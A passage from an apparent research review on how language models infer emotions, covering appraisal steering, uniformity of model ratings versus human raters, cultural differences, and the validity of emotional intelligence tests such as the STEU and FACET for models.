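| The door is green instead of blue | None |
| A neighbour blames himself instead of Tom, but Nadia doesn't know | None |
| The narrator describes the accident more dramatically | None |

The neighbour version is a useful control because it contains words about blame and guilt that do not describe Nadia. The irrelevant edits also show how large a shift has to be to count as evidence. If changing the colour of the door moves the model's anger rating by a point, a one-point drop when Nadia blames herself is not evidence that the model understood her view.

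### Changing appraisals inside the model

Researchers can also leave the text alone and change the model's activations, to test whether the model uses the information that probes detect.

The researchers behind *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* changed appraisals in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as it read people's recalled events from crowd-enVENT:

1. They trained a probe to predict each appraisal from the activations. Its weights give a direction along which, for example, other people's responsibility increases.
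2. They removed the part of that direction that overlapped with the other appraisals, so that increasing other people's responsibility would not also make the event more unpleasant.
3. They added the remaining direction to the activations just before the model named the emotion, or subtracted it, and recorded the new answer.

The change to the activations is:

*x* ← *x* + *β* × *z* / ‖*z*‖

Here *x* is the list of activations, *z* is the direction for the appraisal, and ‖*z*‖ is its length. The number *β* sets the strength of the change. A positive value increases the appraisal and a negative value decreases it.

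Increasing other people's responsibility made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Theorists would expect this shift in Nadia's story. Combined changes also had sensible effects. When the researchers made events more pleasant and other people less responsible, the model answered "pride" more often and stopped answering "joy". When they made events less pleasant and other people less responsible, it answered "guilt" and "fear" more often and stopped answering "anger".

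The method worked in layers 9 to 11 of the model's 16. Changes to earlier layers often had effects that did not fit the theory, and changes to later layers had little effect. The researchers tested appraisal changes only on this one small model from 2024, and only on events for which it had already named the experiencer's emotion. Across the study, models named the emotion for roughly 40% of events, so the results may not apply to harder cases.

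In people's reports, blaming someone else and being angry often go together, so the direction a probe learns for other people's responsibility may partly represent anger. The researchers removed the overlap with other appraisals but not with emotions. Adding the direction might therefore make the model more likely to answer "anger" directly, without changing any judgment about who was responsible. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* acknowledges that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or may even follow from them.

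Researchers could also check whether the shift remains after removing the directions for anger and guilt from the appraisal direction. Another check is to ask the altered model who caused the event. If it names a different emotion but still blames the same person, the intervention did not change the intended appraisal.

The answer format needs checking as well. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests whether such interventions favour an answer's meaning or only its label or position. Its researchers kept each intervention the same but changed how the answers were coded, and the results varied with the model and task. For Nadia's story, researchers could shuffle the emotion labels or ask whether she is more likely to apologise or accuse Tom.

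There is more evidence about how models represent emotions themselves internally. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, studied seven Gemma and Llama models using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found an average of 251 features per model that strongly affected its choice of emotion. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off an emotion's features in the final layers could change about 80% of the answers that had correctly named that emotion.

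Shu and colleagues then learned how much to strengthen or weaken each feature, which raised the models' average F1 from .60 to .70. They removed examples containing words and phrases closely linked to particular emotions, balanced the number of examples for each emotion, and repeated the test. F1 still rose, from .54 to .65, so those words cannot fully explain the gain. But they changed emotion features, not appraisal features, so their results do not show whether the model first judges who is to blame.

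One of their methods could help answer that question. They switched off a group of emotion features in one layer, then restored the features in a later layer to their original values. The share of the lost signal that returns shows how much of the earlier features' effect passes through the later ones:

recovery = (score after restoring − score after switching off) / (original score − score after switching off)

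If the score for "fear" falls from 10 to 4 and then rises to 9, it has recovered 5 of the 6 points it lost, or 83%. Across models, Shu and colleagues found recovery of 73% to 105% for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust.

To look for an appraisal step, researchers could change Nadia's story so that she blames herself, while holding the model's internal representation of responsibility at its value from the version where she blames Tom. If the model still answers "angry", the change of blame affects its answer through that representation. If it switches to "guilty", the change affects its answer in some other way. The test would only work if the representation captured responsibility and not anger, so researchers would first need to separate the two.

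## Do models reproduce the variety of human answers?

A model that gives everyone who feels guilty the same standard profile of guilt can match people's average ratings for guilt and still miss how the events behind it differ. For example, one person may feel guilty because she forgot her mother's birthday, and another because his boss kept him at work during his mother's party, although he could do little about it.

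Human answers vary in two ways. The same emotion goes with different appraisals in different situations, and different people appraise the same situation differently. A model could reproduce either kind of variety without the other.

### Distances within and between emotions

*Too Categorical to be Human* measures variety across situations, using the 270 CoRE scenarios. Each scenario has ratings on 17 appraisal dimensions, which place it as a point in a 17-dimensional space. The scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points, and the researchers calculated two distances:

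- **Within-emotion distance:** they split one emotion's scenarios into two random halves and measured how far apart the halves were. They averaged this over 30 splits and all 15 emotions.
- **Between-emotion distance:** they measured how far apart the clouds of two emotions were, and averaged this over all 105 pairs of emotions.

Both use the Wasserstein distance. For two clouds of *n* points each, one pairs every point in one cloud with a point in the other so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. The distance is then:

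*W*₂ = √((1/*n*) × Σ ‖*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ‖²)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two points in a pair.

An invented example with two appraisals shows what the distances capture. The numbers in brackets are ratings of own responsibility and own control, from 1 to 11, for two events per emotion:

| | Guilt | Shame | Within | Between | Between ÷ within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | (9, 11) and (9, 5) | (6, 7) and (6, 1) | 6 | 5 | 0.8 |
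| Model | (9, 9) and (9, 7) | (6, 5) and (6, 3) | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

The model's average ratings are identical to people's, at (9, 8) for guilt and (6, 4) for shame. But people's ratings differ much more between the two guilt events than the model's do, as the ratio in the last column shows.

### Tighter, more distinct emotions

The researchers gave eight models the same questions as the 41 people whose data they had kept, and standardised all the ratings before calculating the distances. The last column shows how well a classifier could identify the emotion from the appraisal ratings:

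| | Within | Between | Ratio | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.60 | 4.65 | 1.29 | .26 |
| QwQ 32B | 2.80 | 5.31 | 1.90 | .63 |
| o4-mini | 2.57 | 5.36 | 2.08 | .69 |
| Phi 4 | 2.50 | 5.32 | 2.13 | .69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.45 | 5.39 | 2.20 | .71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.38 | 5.42 | 2.28 | .73 |
| Muse Glimmer | 2.26 | 5.43 | 2.40 | .80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.22 | 5.38 | 2.43 | .74 |
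| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.15 | 5.44 | 2.53 | .80 |

Every model placed events with the same emotion closer together than people did, by 22% to 40%, and placed different emotions further apart, by 14% to 17%. The newest models differed most from people.

Models particularly exaggerated the importance of who was responsible. In their ratings, emotions with different responsible parties, such as anger and guilt, were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart as emotions with the same responsible party. For people, the ratio was 1.06, not significantly different from 1.

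Guilt and shame show how much the result depends on which emotions are compared. The classifier mislabelled 47% of shame scenarios as guilt when it used human ratings, but 23% when it used models' ratings. A second classifier, which chose only between guilt and shame, was right 55% of the time with human ratings, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 85% of the time with Gemini 3.7 Flash's ratings but only 56% with QwQ's.

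### How much of the gap is noise?

Each human point averages about 3.7 ratings from the people who happened to rate that scenario, while each model point is a single answer from one model. Noise in the human ratings scatters the points, which makes emotions look more varied and less distinct. The researchers tried to correct for this noise in two ways.

The human ratio rose with the number of raters included in the calculation, from 1.09 with one rater per scenario to 1.29 with all of them. A fitted curve gives an estimate of 1.39 for an unlimited number of raters, still well below QwQ's 1.90.

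The other was to add random noise to the models' ratings, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of each human average. This lowered the models' ratios to between 1.51 and 1.80. In all five runs, every model still had significantly larger between-emotion distances than people did. Seven models also had significantly smaller within-emotion distances in every run, and QwQ did in three.

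The direction of the difference therefore stays the same, but its size is uncertain. The models' average ratio falls from 2.24 to 1.67 when they have the same noise as people, which removes about 60% of the gap, while the fitted curve removes only about 10%. The 60% estimate is more consistent with the reliability of .441 reported for the human averages, which implies that more than half of their variance comes from differences between raters. The classification results are more robust. With added noise, the models' F1 scores were .52 to .69, and 73% of the average gap remained.

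Neither correction fully separates variety across situations from differences between people. Different people rated different scenarios, so the ratings of two guilt scenarios may be far apart partly because one scenario had stricter raters. If each person rated every scenario for one emotion, that person's within-emotion distance could be compared more cleanly with a model's. This would have been feasible, since each participant rated 30 scenarios and no emotion has more than 25.

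### Do models resemble one another more than people do?

The researchers also measured how far apart two models' clouds were for the same emotion. For a human comparison, they randomly divided the participants into eight groups of about five, and repeated this 300 times. The average distance was 2.37 between two models and 4.14 between two human groups. Models from the same company were not detectably closer to each other than models from different companies.

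A second measure compared only how each model or human group ranked the 17 appraisals for an emotion, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was .90 among the models and .62 among the human groups. The human groups agreed nearly as much as the models about happiness (.84 against .94), but much less about disgust (.38 against .85).

This result is less secure than the one about distances within and between emotions. Adding noise to the models' ratings raised the distance between two models to 3.76, close to the 4.14 for human groups. A group of five people had also rated only about 6.6 of an emotion's scenarios, while a model had rated all 17 or so, and clouds with fewer points tend to look further apart. A separate correction, which reduced the models' clouds to the size of the human ones, raised the distance between models from 2.38 to 2.77.

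After either correction, the models were still closer together than the human groups on all 15 emotions, but the researchers did not apply both at once. Matching the size added about 0.4, roughly the gap that remained after adding noise, so the two corrections together might remove most of the difference.

### Labels, personas and training

Naming the emotion in the prompts may have encouraged textbook answers. When the researchers removed this label, the models' ratios fell to between 1.47 and 2.01. These were still higher than people's, even though people had seen the label. More than half of the average gap disappeared, which suggests that the label caused much of the uniformity.

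Without the label, however, 47% of the models' answers did not match the intended emotion. No model's answers matched contempt, and frustration was the most common replacement. Another language model sorted the answers, seeing only what the models said they would feel. Some mismatches may therefore reflect ordinary vocabulary, since people who feel contempt for a colleague may well say they are frustrated.

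If a model treats a contempt scenario as frustration, its ratings count towards the wrong cloud. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the scenarios each model had matched correctly. The models' ratios were 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24 to 1.33 for people on the same scenarios. These comparisons don't include the noise correction, so the true gap without labels is probably smaller.

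The researchers also tested whether telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person produces more variety. Personas from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan made no statistically detectable difference to the ratings. Personas described as high or low on each of five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, increased the variety within emotions.

Despite the greater variety, the ratings moved further from the human ones in 81% of the combinations of model and personality. Low agreeableness moved them furthest. High openness changed only 4% of the pairings of an emotion with an appraisal, while low openness changed 47%, so the models seem to answer as open-minded people would by default.

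To find out when the uniformity arises, the researchers tested six versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, saved at different stages of training. Late in pretraining, when the model had learned only to predict text, its ratings varied little overall. Events with the same emotion were already closer together than in human ratings, and so were different emotions. Different emotions moved apart mainly during the next stage, which used many examples of reasoning. Later training to follow instructions made the model more decisive about each answer but hardly changed these distances.

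This is evidence that the final stages of training did not cause the uniformity, at least in this one family of small models. However, the researchers used only the most probable rating for each question, so if an early version gave similar probabilities to a 3 and a 9, that spread did not count as variety.

### Which disagreements should a model reproduce?

CoRE averages people's ratings of each scenario, so its main results do not show whether models can reproduce disagreement about a single event. A model should not reproduce all of that disagreement, since some of it comes from mistakes.

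In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) looked for patterns in how annotators disagree. Three research assistants labelled 1,677 short passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each. Two of them listed the same emotion first for 42% of the passages but shared at least one emotion for 62%. Much of their apparent disagreement was therefore about which emotion to list first.

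The third assistant had labelled only 184 passages. Counting the unlabelled passages as "no emotion" gave an F1 of about .08 for agreement with each of the other two assistants. On the 184 passages alone, F1 was about .39. Part of the increase may come from the choice of passages, since the other two assistants also agreed with each other more on these.

Some disagreements were between alternative readings of the same passage. When one assistant chose fear, another chose anticipation about 1.5 times as often as usual. Yet each assistant chose both labels together less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternatives.

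People can also agree that an emotion is present but disagree about how strong it is. In a collection of English texts rated from 0 to 3 for six emotions, Öhman and colleagues found that disagreement about whether an emotion was present ranged from low for anger to high for fear. Once people had recognised an emotion, their disagreement about its strength was similar for all six.

Öhman and colleagues stress that such patterns do not prove why any two people disagreed. Some further checks could narrow down the cause:

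| Possible reason for a difference | How to check | Should a model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Ask the same person again later | No |
| A missing answer | Record blanks separately from "no emotion" | No |
| Different use of the scale or labels | Compare each person with others on the same items | Only to imitate particular raters |
| An ambiguous text | Let people give several possible answers | Yes, by naming the alternatives |
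| A different appraisal of the event | Ask people to explain their answers | Yes, given enough information about the person |

CoRE's participants differed from one another in stable ways that carelessness cannot explain, so part of the human variety that models lack is real. The size of that part is unknown because the researchers never asked anyone the same question twice.

### Can models tell what people will disagree about?

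Within the same task, people can agree almost unanimously on some items and disagree on others, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) notes. A model that understands a situation should be able to tell roughly which parts are open to interpretation.

Sun and colleagues tested this with the 500 CAREBench stories that five observers had rated. They ran four open models repeatedly on each story and calculated how much each model's answers varied on each of the 22 appraisal ratings. They then compared this with how much the observers had disagreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's answers varied most exactly where people disagreed most:

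| Model | Story alone | With personas | With explanations of the appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | .20 | .22 | .27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .09 | −.06 | .13 |
| PsyLLM | .08 | .03 | .23 |
| EmoLLaMA 13B | −.06 | −.09 | −.12 |

The personas, which described age, personality and other characteristics, barely helped Qwen and made the other three models worse. Explanations helped three of the four models a little. With the story alone, the rating that varied most across Qwen's answers matched the one observers disagreed on most in only 5.4% of cases, compared with 4.5% for guessing.

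Five people give only a rough estimate of how contentious a question is, so even an excellent model would score well below 1. The result shows a clear weakness in small open models, but Sun and colleagues did not run this test on GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest models in their study.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* reports a similar result for emotion labels. The researchers collected 40 answers from each model for each of 2,000 Reddit comments. They measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread over more labels. The correlation between the entropy of the model's answers and the entropy of people's answers was .23 for GPT-5.4-mini, .20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, .22 for Llama 3.1 8B and .24 for Qwen3-8B.

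RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on labelled comments from the same collection, reached .47. The comments therefore contain clues about how much people will disagree, and a model can learn to use them. RoBERTa's score may be too high if its training data included some of the test comments.

In both studies, repeated answers measure only one model's uncertainty. A model could give the same answer every time and still be able to predict that people would disagree with it. Researchers could also ask the model directly, "How would 100 people answer this question?"

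### Favourite points on the scale

Tak and Gratch found that GPT-4's ratings of Skerry and Saxe's 200 stories clustered at one or both ends of the scale, while people's ratings tended more towards the middle. The close correlations between the two sets of ratings do not reveal this difference.

Comparisons of how much model and human answers vary should use individual human ratings, because averages can fall in the middle of the scale even when individual people choose the ends. For example, if half the readers rate an event 1 and the other half rate it 9, the average is 5.

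Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, measured how many points on a six-point scale a group of answers effectively used:

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers at point *i*. *N* is 2 if the answers are split evenly between two points, and 6 if all six points are equally common. Participants in the United States effectively used 4.94 points, and those in Mexico and Chile used 5.26. Six models answering for the same groups used an average of 2.79 points for the United States, 3.30 for Mexico and 3.23 for Chile.

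The models answered each question 190 times with the same brief description of who they were supposed to be, whereas the human answers came from hundreds of different people. One person answering 190 times would also use fewer points on the scale than hundreds of people would.

### Cultural differences

Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected answers to a survey on how strongly people express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. In an earlier study, 598 European American and Latin American participants had completed the same survey. Some of the emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, connect people with each other, while others, such as pride and anger, express individuality. Latin Americans expressed the connecting emotions more strongly than European Americans did, and the individual emotions less strongly.

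All six models expressed the connecting emotions more strongly for both groups. The models were DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B, several of which date from 2024. So they were wrong about European Americans, even though their training data probably contain a lot of text by and about this group. The researchers suggest that training models to be agreeable may have contributed.

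Making the models' answers more random did not solve the problem. Qwen's answers became more varied but matched the human pattern less well. Changing the language of the prompts had a clearer effect. All six models matched the human results better when the prompts for Mexican and Chilean personas were in English, even though the participants from those countries had answered in Spanish.

The models' answers also changed with the question format. In the survey, Latin Americans were more expressive overall. Only Mistral and Qwen reproduced this when the models gave ratings. When the models instead had to choose which of two people would be more expressive, Mistral and Qwen usually chose the European American, and the other four usually chose the Latin American. This inconsistency makes the answers poor evidence of what the models know about a culture.

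This survey concerns how people express their own emotions, so it does not directly test whether models can infer someone else's. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) comes closer by examining which emotions models attribute to people of different nationalities. The attributions differed significantly between nationalities, but exaggerated cultural norms and often did not match human responses, especially for negative emotions such as anger. The nationality personas in CoRE had no such effect, perhaps because the prompts had already named the emotion, so stereotypes could not affect which one the model chose.

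*Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tests 17 models in seven languages on situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures. Models that were consistent across languages did not necessarily match each culture's answers. A model that gives the same answer in every language for such a situation must be wrong about some of the people it describes.

Most of the human data discussed above cannot reveal errors of this kind. CoRE's raters all lived in the United States, CAREBench's lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and crowd-enVENT's writers were native English speakers. CoRE predicts that a more diverse group would vary more and make the models look even more uniform, but it does not test this. Testing it would require people in several countries to rate the same scenarios in their own languages, with enough raters in each country to tell cultural differences from individual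 ones.

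## Do emotional intelligence scores mean the same for a model as for a person?

Psychologists design emotional intelligence tests to compare people, and the scores are useful because they are linked to how people behave outside the test. For example, *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) cites evidence that people who know more about emotions come across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. This link may not hold for language models, even though a model can outscore most people on the same test.

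### How the tests work

Ability tests of emotional intelligence have right and wrong answers, unlike many personality questionnaires, in which people describe themselves. Many ability tests draw on a theory by the psychologists John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso, who divide emotional intelligence into perceiving emotions, using them in thinking, understanding them and managing them.

In one item of the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is relief, because something unpleasant has ended.

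Test designers can set the answer key in several ways:

- **Theory:** the correct answer is the one a psychological theory predicts. The STEU uses appraisal theory.
- **Experts:** specialists judge the options, and the one they favour is correct.
- **Consensus:** the correct answer is the one most people in a large sample chose. In some versions, an option chosen by 60% of the sample earns 0.6 points and one chosen by 10% earns 0.1.

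Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests to six models, all since replaced by newer ones: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT (ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1). Each model took each test ten times. The human scores come from the studies in which the tests' designers had first tried them out, with 112 to 200 people per test:

| Test | Task | Source of the key | Guessing | People | Models |
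|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name an emotion or its cause | Appraisal theory | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name a pair of emotions | Theory and data on emotional cues | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action | Experts | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose the two thoughts you would have | Research on helpful and unhelpful thoughts | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose how you would respond to someone else's emotion | Conflict management theory | 20% | 45% | 75% |

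Overall, the models averaged 81% and people 56%. Every model beat the human average on every test.

The size of the models' lead depends on which people they are compared with. The students and university staff who first took GECo Management scored 45%, but a later group of online participants scored 54% on the same items. The significance tests treat ten runs of each of six models as 60 separate test-takers, although runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Neither problem is large enough to remove the models' lead.

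### Knowing what helps and doing it

In one GECo Regulation item, you finish an important project and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You choose two of four thoughts. You earn points for accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied and for remembering the client's praise, but not for thinking that you should have worked on everything at once or that your boss is always unfair.

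People answering this item have to say what they would think, which may differ from what would be best to think. Someone may know that brooding is unhelpful but honestly answer that they would brood. This could explain why people scored only 56% when guessing gives 50%. A model has no boss and no habit of brooding, so it can answer the item as a question about which thoughts are helpful.

The models outscored people by 30 percentage points on the two GECo tests, which ask what the test-taker would think or do, and by 18 to 26 points on the other three tests. Part of the lead may therefore come from people describing their usual behaviour while models give the recommended answer.

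Schlegel and colleagues recognise that people's usual performance often falls short of their best because of tiredness, mood or competing demands. They argue that models can perform at their best every time. That is plausible for test questions, but a model that chooses the recommended answer on a test may still not respond that way in a conversation.

### When GPT-4 writes the test

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, including the answer key, after it had taken the originals and they had corrected its mistakes. They adjusted their instructions until the new items had the right format, then gave both versions to 467 people in five separate studies. The participants also took a vocabulary test and a second emotional intelligence test.

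People's average scores were almost the same on the original and new tests, at 62% and 63%. But the new STEM was much easier than the original (93% against 69%), and the new GEMOK-Blends was much harder (47% against 68%).

People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on its new version, with an average correlation of .46. The correlations ranged from .27 for GEMOK-Blends to .74 for GECo Regulation. The new tests correlated slightly less than the originals with a second emotional intelligence test (.24 against .32), but the difference was not statistically significant.

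To check whether ChatGPT-4 had just reworded the original items, the researchers had 434 other people compare the old and new scenarios. Only 13 of the 105 new scenarios scored 5 or more out of 7 for similarity to any original, and most of these shared a topic but differed in detail.

*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, an article about the study, argues that being able to both solve and write such tests reflects a high level of conceptual understanding. Solving the tests shows that models can identify the answers test designers consider correct, while writing them shows that ChatGPT-4 can produce new items that partly measure the same thing in people as the original tests.

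But writing a test item can be easier than answering one. The writer can start from "relief" and describe an event that typically causes it, while the test-taker has to infer the emotion from the event. In the study, ChatGPT-4 also could not judge how hard its items would be for people. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that it can produce a first draft of a test but cannot replace trials with people.

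### Have the models seen the answers?

Anyone can download the full item lists for the STEU, the STEM and GEMOK-Blends, so models may have seen them in training. Schlegel and colleagues did not test for this directly, but the models scored highest on GECo Regulation, whose copyrighted items the researchers could not print in their article. Memorised items are therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, although copyrighted text can also end up in training data.

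A direct test of memorisation would compare models' scores on published items with their scores on new items of similar difficulty. Researchers could give models from other companies the items ChatGPT-4 wrote, which 467 people have already answered. If those models' lead over people is smaller on the new items than on the published ones, memorisation is a likely reason. An equal lead would make memorisation less likely, but items written by one model may also be unusually easy for other models.

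Another approach is to reword the published items. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, did this for questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They had GPT-5 rephrase each item, corrected the results by hand, and gave both versions to 17 models and 150 people. Minor rewording changed the models' answers only modestly, so the answers depend little on the exact wording. But a model trained on a lot of text about a questionnaire could still recognise a reworded item.

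### Typical answers and textbook answers

A consensus key favours models because, like majority scoring, it rewards the usual answer. None of the five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used has such a key, so this objection doesn't apply directly to their results.

Language models have read psychology textbooks, and most of the answer keys come from psychological theory, so a high score cannot show that the keys are correct. In one STEU item, Alfonso's supervisor leaves, and the key scores "relief" as correct even if he would really feel joy. Schlegel and colleagues see the models' broad reading as an advantage, because individuals have only their own knowledge and experience to rely on. That view is reasonable if the keys are correct.

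Researchers could test models on items where most people choose an option that the key counts as wrong. A model that imitates the typical person would choose the popular option, and one that follows the theory would choose the keyed option. If the person who felt the emotion reported it, that report could show which option was right.

### Do models find the same items hard?

A person's low score on an emotional intelligence test usually has familiar causes, such as limited knowledge of emotions, a small vocabulary or inattention. Models can fail for other reasons, so a model and a person with the same score may have little in common.

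Schlegel and colleagues compared how difficult 105 items were for people and for models. The share of people who got an item right correlated at .46 with the share of model answers that were correct. The researchers suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text similarly.

A correlation of .46 is weak evidence that models and people use the same method, because one group's results account for only about a fifth of the variation in the other's. Noise in the human scores can't explain much of the mismatch, since at least 100 people answered each item. The models agreed closely with one another about which items were hard (.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Some items may also be hard for both models and people because they are vague or have a questionable answer key.

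A better test would compare the wrong answers that people and models choose. If people who miss the item about Alfonso mostly choose joy, and models that miss it mostly choose regret, the two groups are probably misreading it in different ways.

### When test scores do not predict behaviour

Jung and colleagues went further and compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They tested models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemini) and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. Each questionnaire had a matching task:

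| Questionnaire | Task | What counted as a sign of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | More stereotypical wording for one gender |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users | Better-off areas for white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise people on everyday dilemmas | Advice that upholds a value such as care or authority |

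The models' answers were fairly consistent when the researchers reworded an item or changed a colon to a question mark, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were particularly inconsistent.

The questionnaire scores correlated with one another as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour in the matching task. For sexism and racism, some of the correlations between scores and behaviour were even negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers sometimes showed more bias in the task.

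With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about .48 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the weaker negative correlations may be due to chance. The tasks may also measure something other than the trait. For example, a model might recommend different neighbourhoods to Black and white users because it has learned where people of each group tend to live.

Emotional intelligence tests ask for correct answers, whereas these questionnaires ask for attitudes. Developers train models not to express prejudice, which could easily change what a model says about women without changing how it writes reference letters. It is less obvious why a model would fail to apply its knowledge of emotions outside the test. But GECo, much like a questionnaire, asks test-takers what they would do, and a model's answer might predict its behaviour just as poorly.

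The study also shows that tests can correlate with one another as expected without predicting what a model does.

### Emotional skill or general ability?

Scores on two emotional intelligence tests might also agree because models that are good at everything do well on both. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

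The standard way to check both is a latent factor model, which explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a model's test scores, and *f* is its level on each underlying ability. *L* is how strongly each ability affects each test score, and *e* is error.

Suppose two emotion tests depend on general ability with a weight of .8 and on emotional skill with a weight of .3, while a maths test depends only on general ability, also with a weight of .8. If the two abilities are unrelated and all scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlations are:

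| Pair of tests | Calculation | Correlation | After removing general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two emotion tests | .8² + .3² | .73 | .25 |
| Emotion and maths | .8² | .64 | 0 |

Only the comparison with the maths test shows that most of the .73 correlation between the emotion tests comes from general ability. The correlation alone is therefore not strong evidence of emotional skill.

Real benchmark scores have a similar problem. Kearns cites an average correlation of .56 between tests in Burnell and colleagues' study of 29 models, and .73 in Ilić and Gignac's study of 591. Models with more parameters do better on most tasks, so an "ability" extracted from these scores may mostly reflect size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities, and both abilities and measurement error affect test scores. On a large set of general benchmarks, this approach removed a dominant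 factor that seemed to reflect size and predicted results on new tasks better than a rival method.

The concern also applies to emotional intelligence tests, though Kearns did not analyse them. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) report in *AttuneBench* that scores on EQ-Bench, a test based on invented dialogues, correlate strongly with scores on general reasoning benchmarks. They say this makes it unclear whether EQ-Bench isolates emotional intelligence.

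Samples of models also differ from samples of people. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. The models available also change within months, so a pattern found in last year's models may not hold for this year's.

### FACET: good at the questions, poor in conversation

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* compares answers to test questions with replies to people in distress. Its test, FACET, has 480 items in both Chinese and English. A GPT model drafted most of them, and a panel of psychologists and psychotherapists rewrote and selected them.

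In 300 of the items, the model chooses from fixed answers. It has to name a stated or hidden emotion, predict how someone will feel, choose a suitable response to a social dilemma, or judge how serious a suicide risk is. In the rest, it writes a reply to someone with a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of replies for qualities such as empathy and naturalness, and the results gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. These are the English results:

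| Model | Correct on fixed-answer questions | Rating for replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 1079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 1263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 1164 |
| GLM 4.5 | 43.7% | 1150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 891 |

In English, GPT-5 ranked second on the questions but eighth for its replies. In Chinese, it ranked second on the questions and last for its replies. Kimi K2 ranked in the middle on the questions but wrote the best-rated English replies. GPT-5 won only 1.4% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2, excluding draws.

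One user had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao pointed out that contrast and how much it must have hurt. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed ways to raise the issue with him.

GPT-5 may have understood the situation but defaulted to practical advice. Researchers could check this by asking it to answer as a close friend would, without lists. If its rating rose sharply, the low score would reflect its usual style more than a lack of ability.

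The ratings also depend heavily on the judge. The researchers chose Gemini after comparing several models' judgments with those of professional counsellors, but no users rated the replies in the main test. Gemini was also one of the models being tested, though its replies did not receive unusually high ratings. The scoring penalised English replies of more than about 300 words, which may have lowered the scores of models that give detailed advice.

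In FACET, models' rankings for answering questions and for writing replies correlate at −.32 in English and −.30 in Chinese, calculated from the published averages. With only nine models, the true correlation in English could plausibly be anywhere from about −.8 to .45. FACET is evidence against a close link between the two skills, but it cannot show that models with better answers write worse replies.

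Results within the fixed-answer questions are uncertain too. Kimi scored highest in English on social dilemmas (69%) and lowest on hidden emotions (23%). But the nine models' scores on social dilemmas ranged from 57% to 69%, and there were only 60 of these items, so the choice of items alone gives each score a standard error of about six percentage points.

Models have a clearer difficulty with hidden emotions. No model got more than 38% of these items right in English, while the best score for openly expressed emotions was 60%. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why. The colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "hurt", but the answer key lists "dissatisfaction". The answer format may be part of the problem, since a model has to pick exactly the right label or labels from 62.

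### AttuneBench: 200 real conversations

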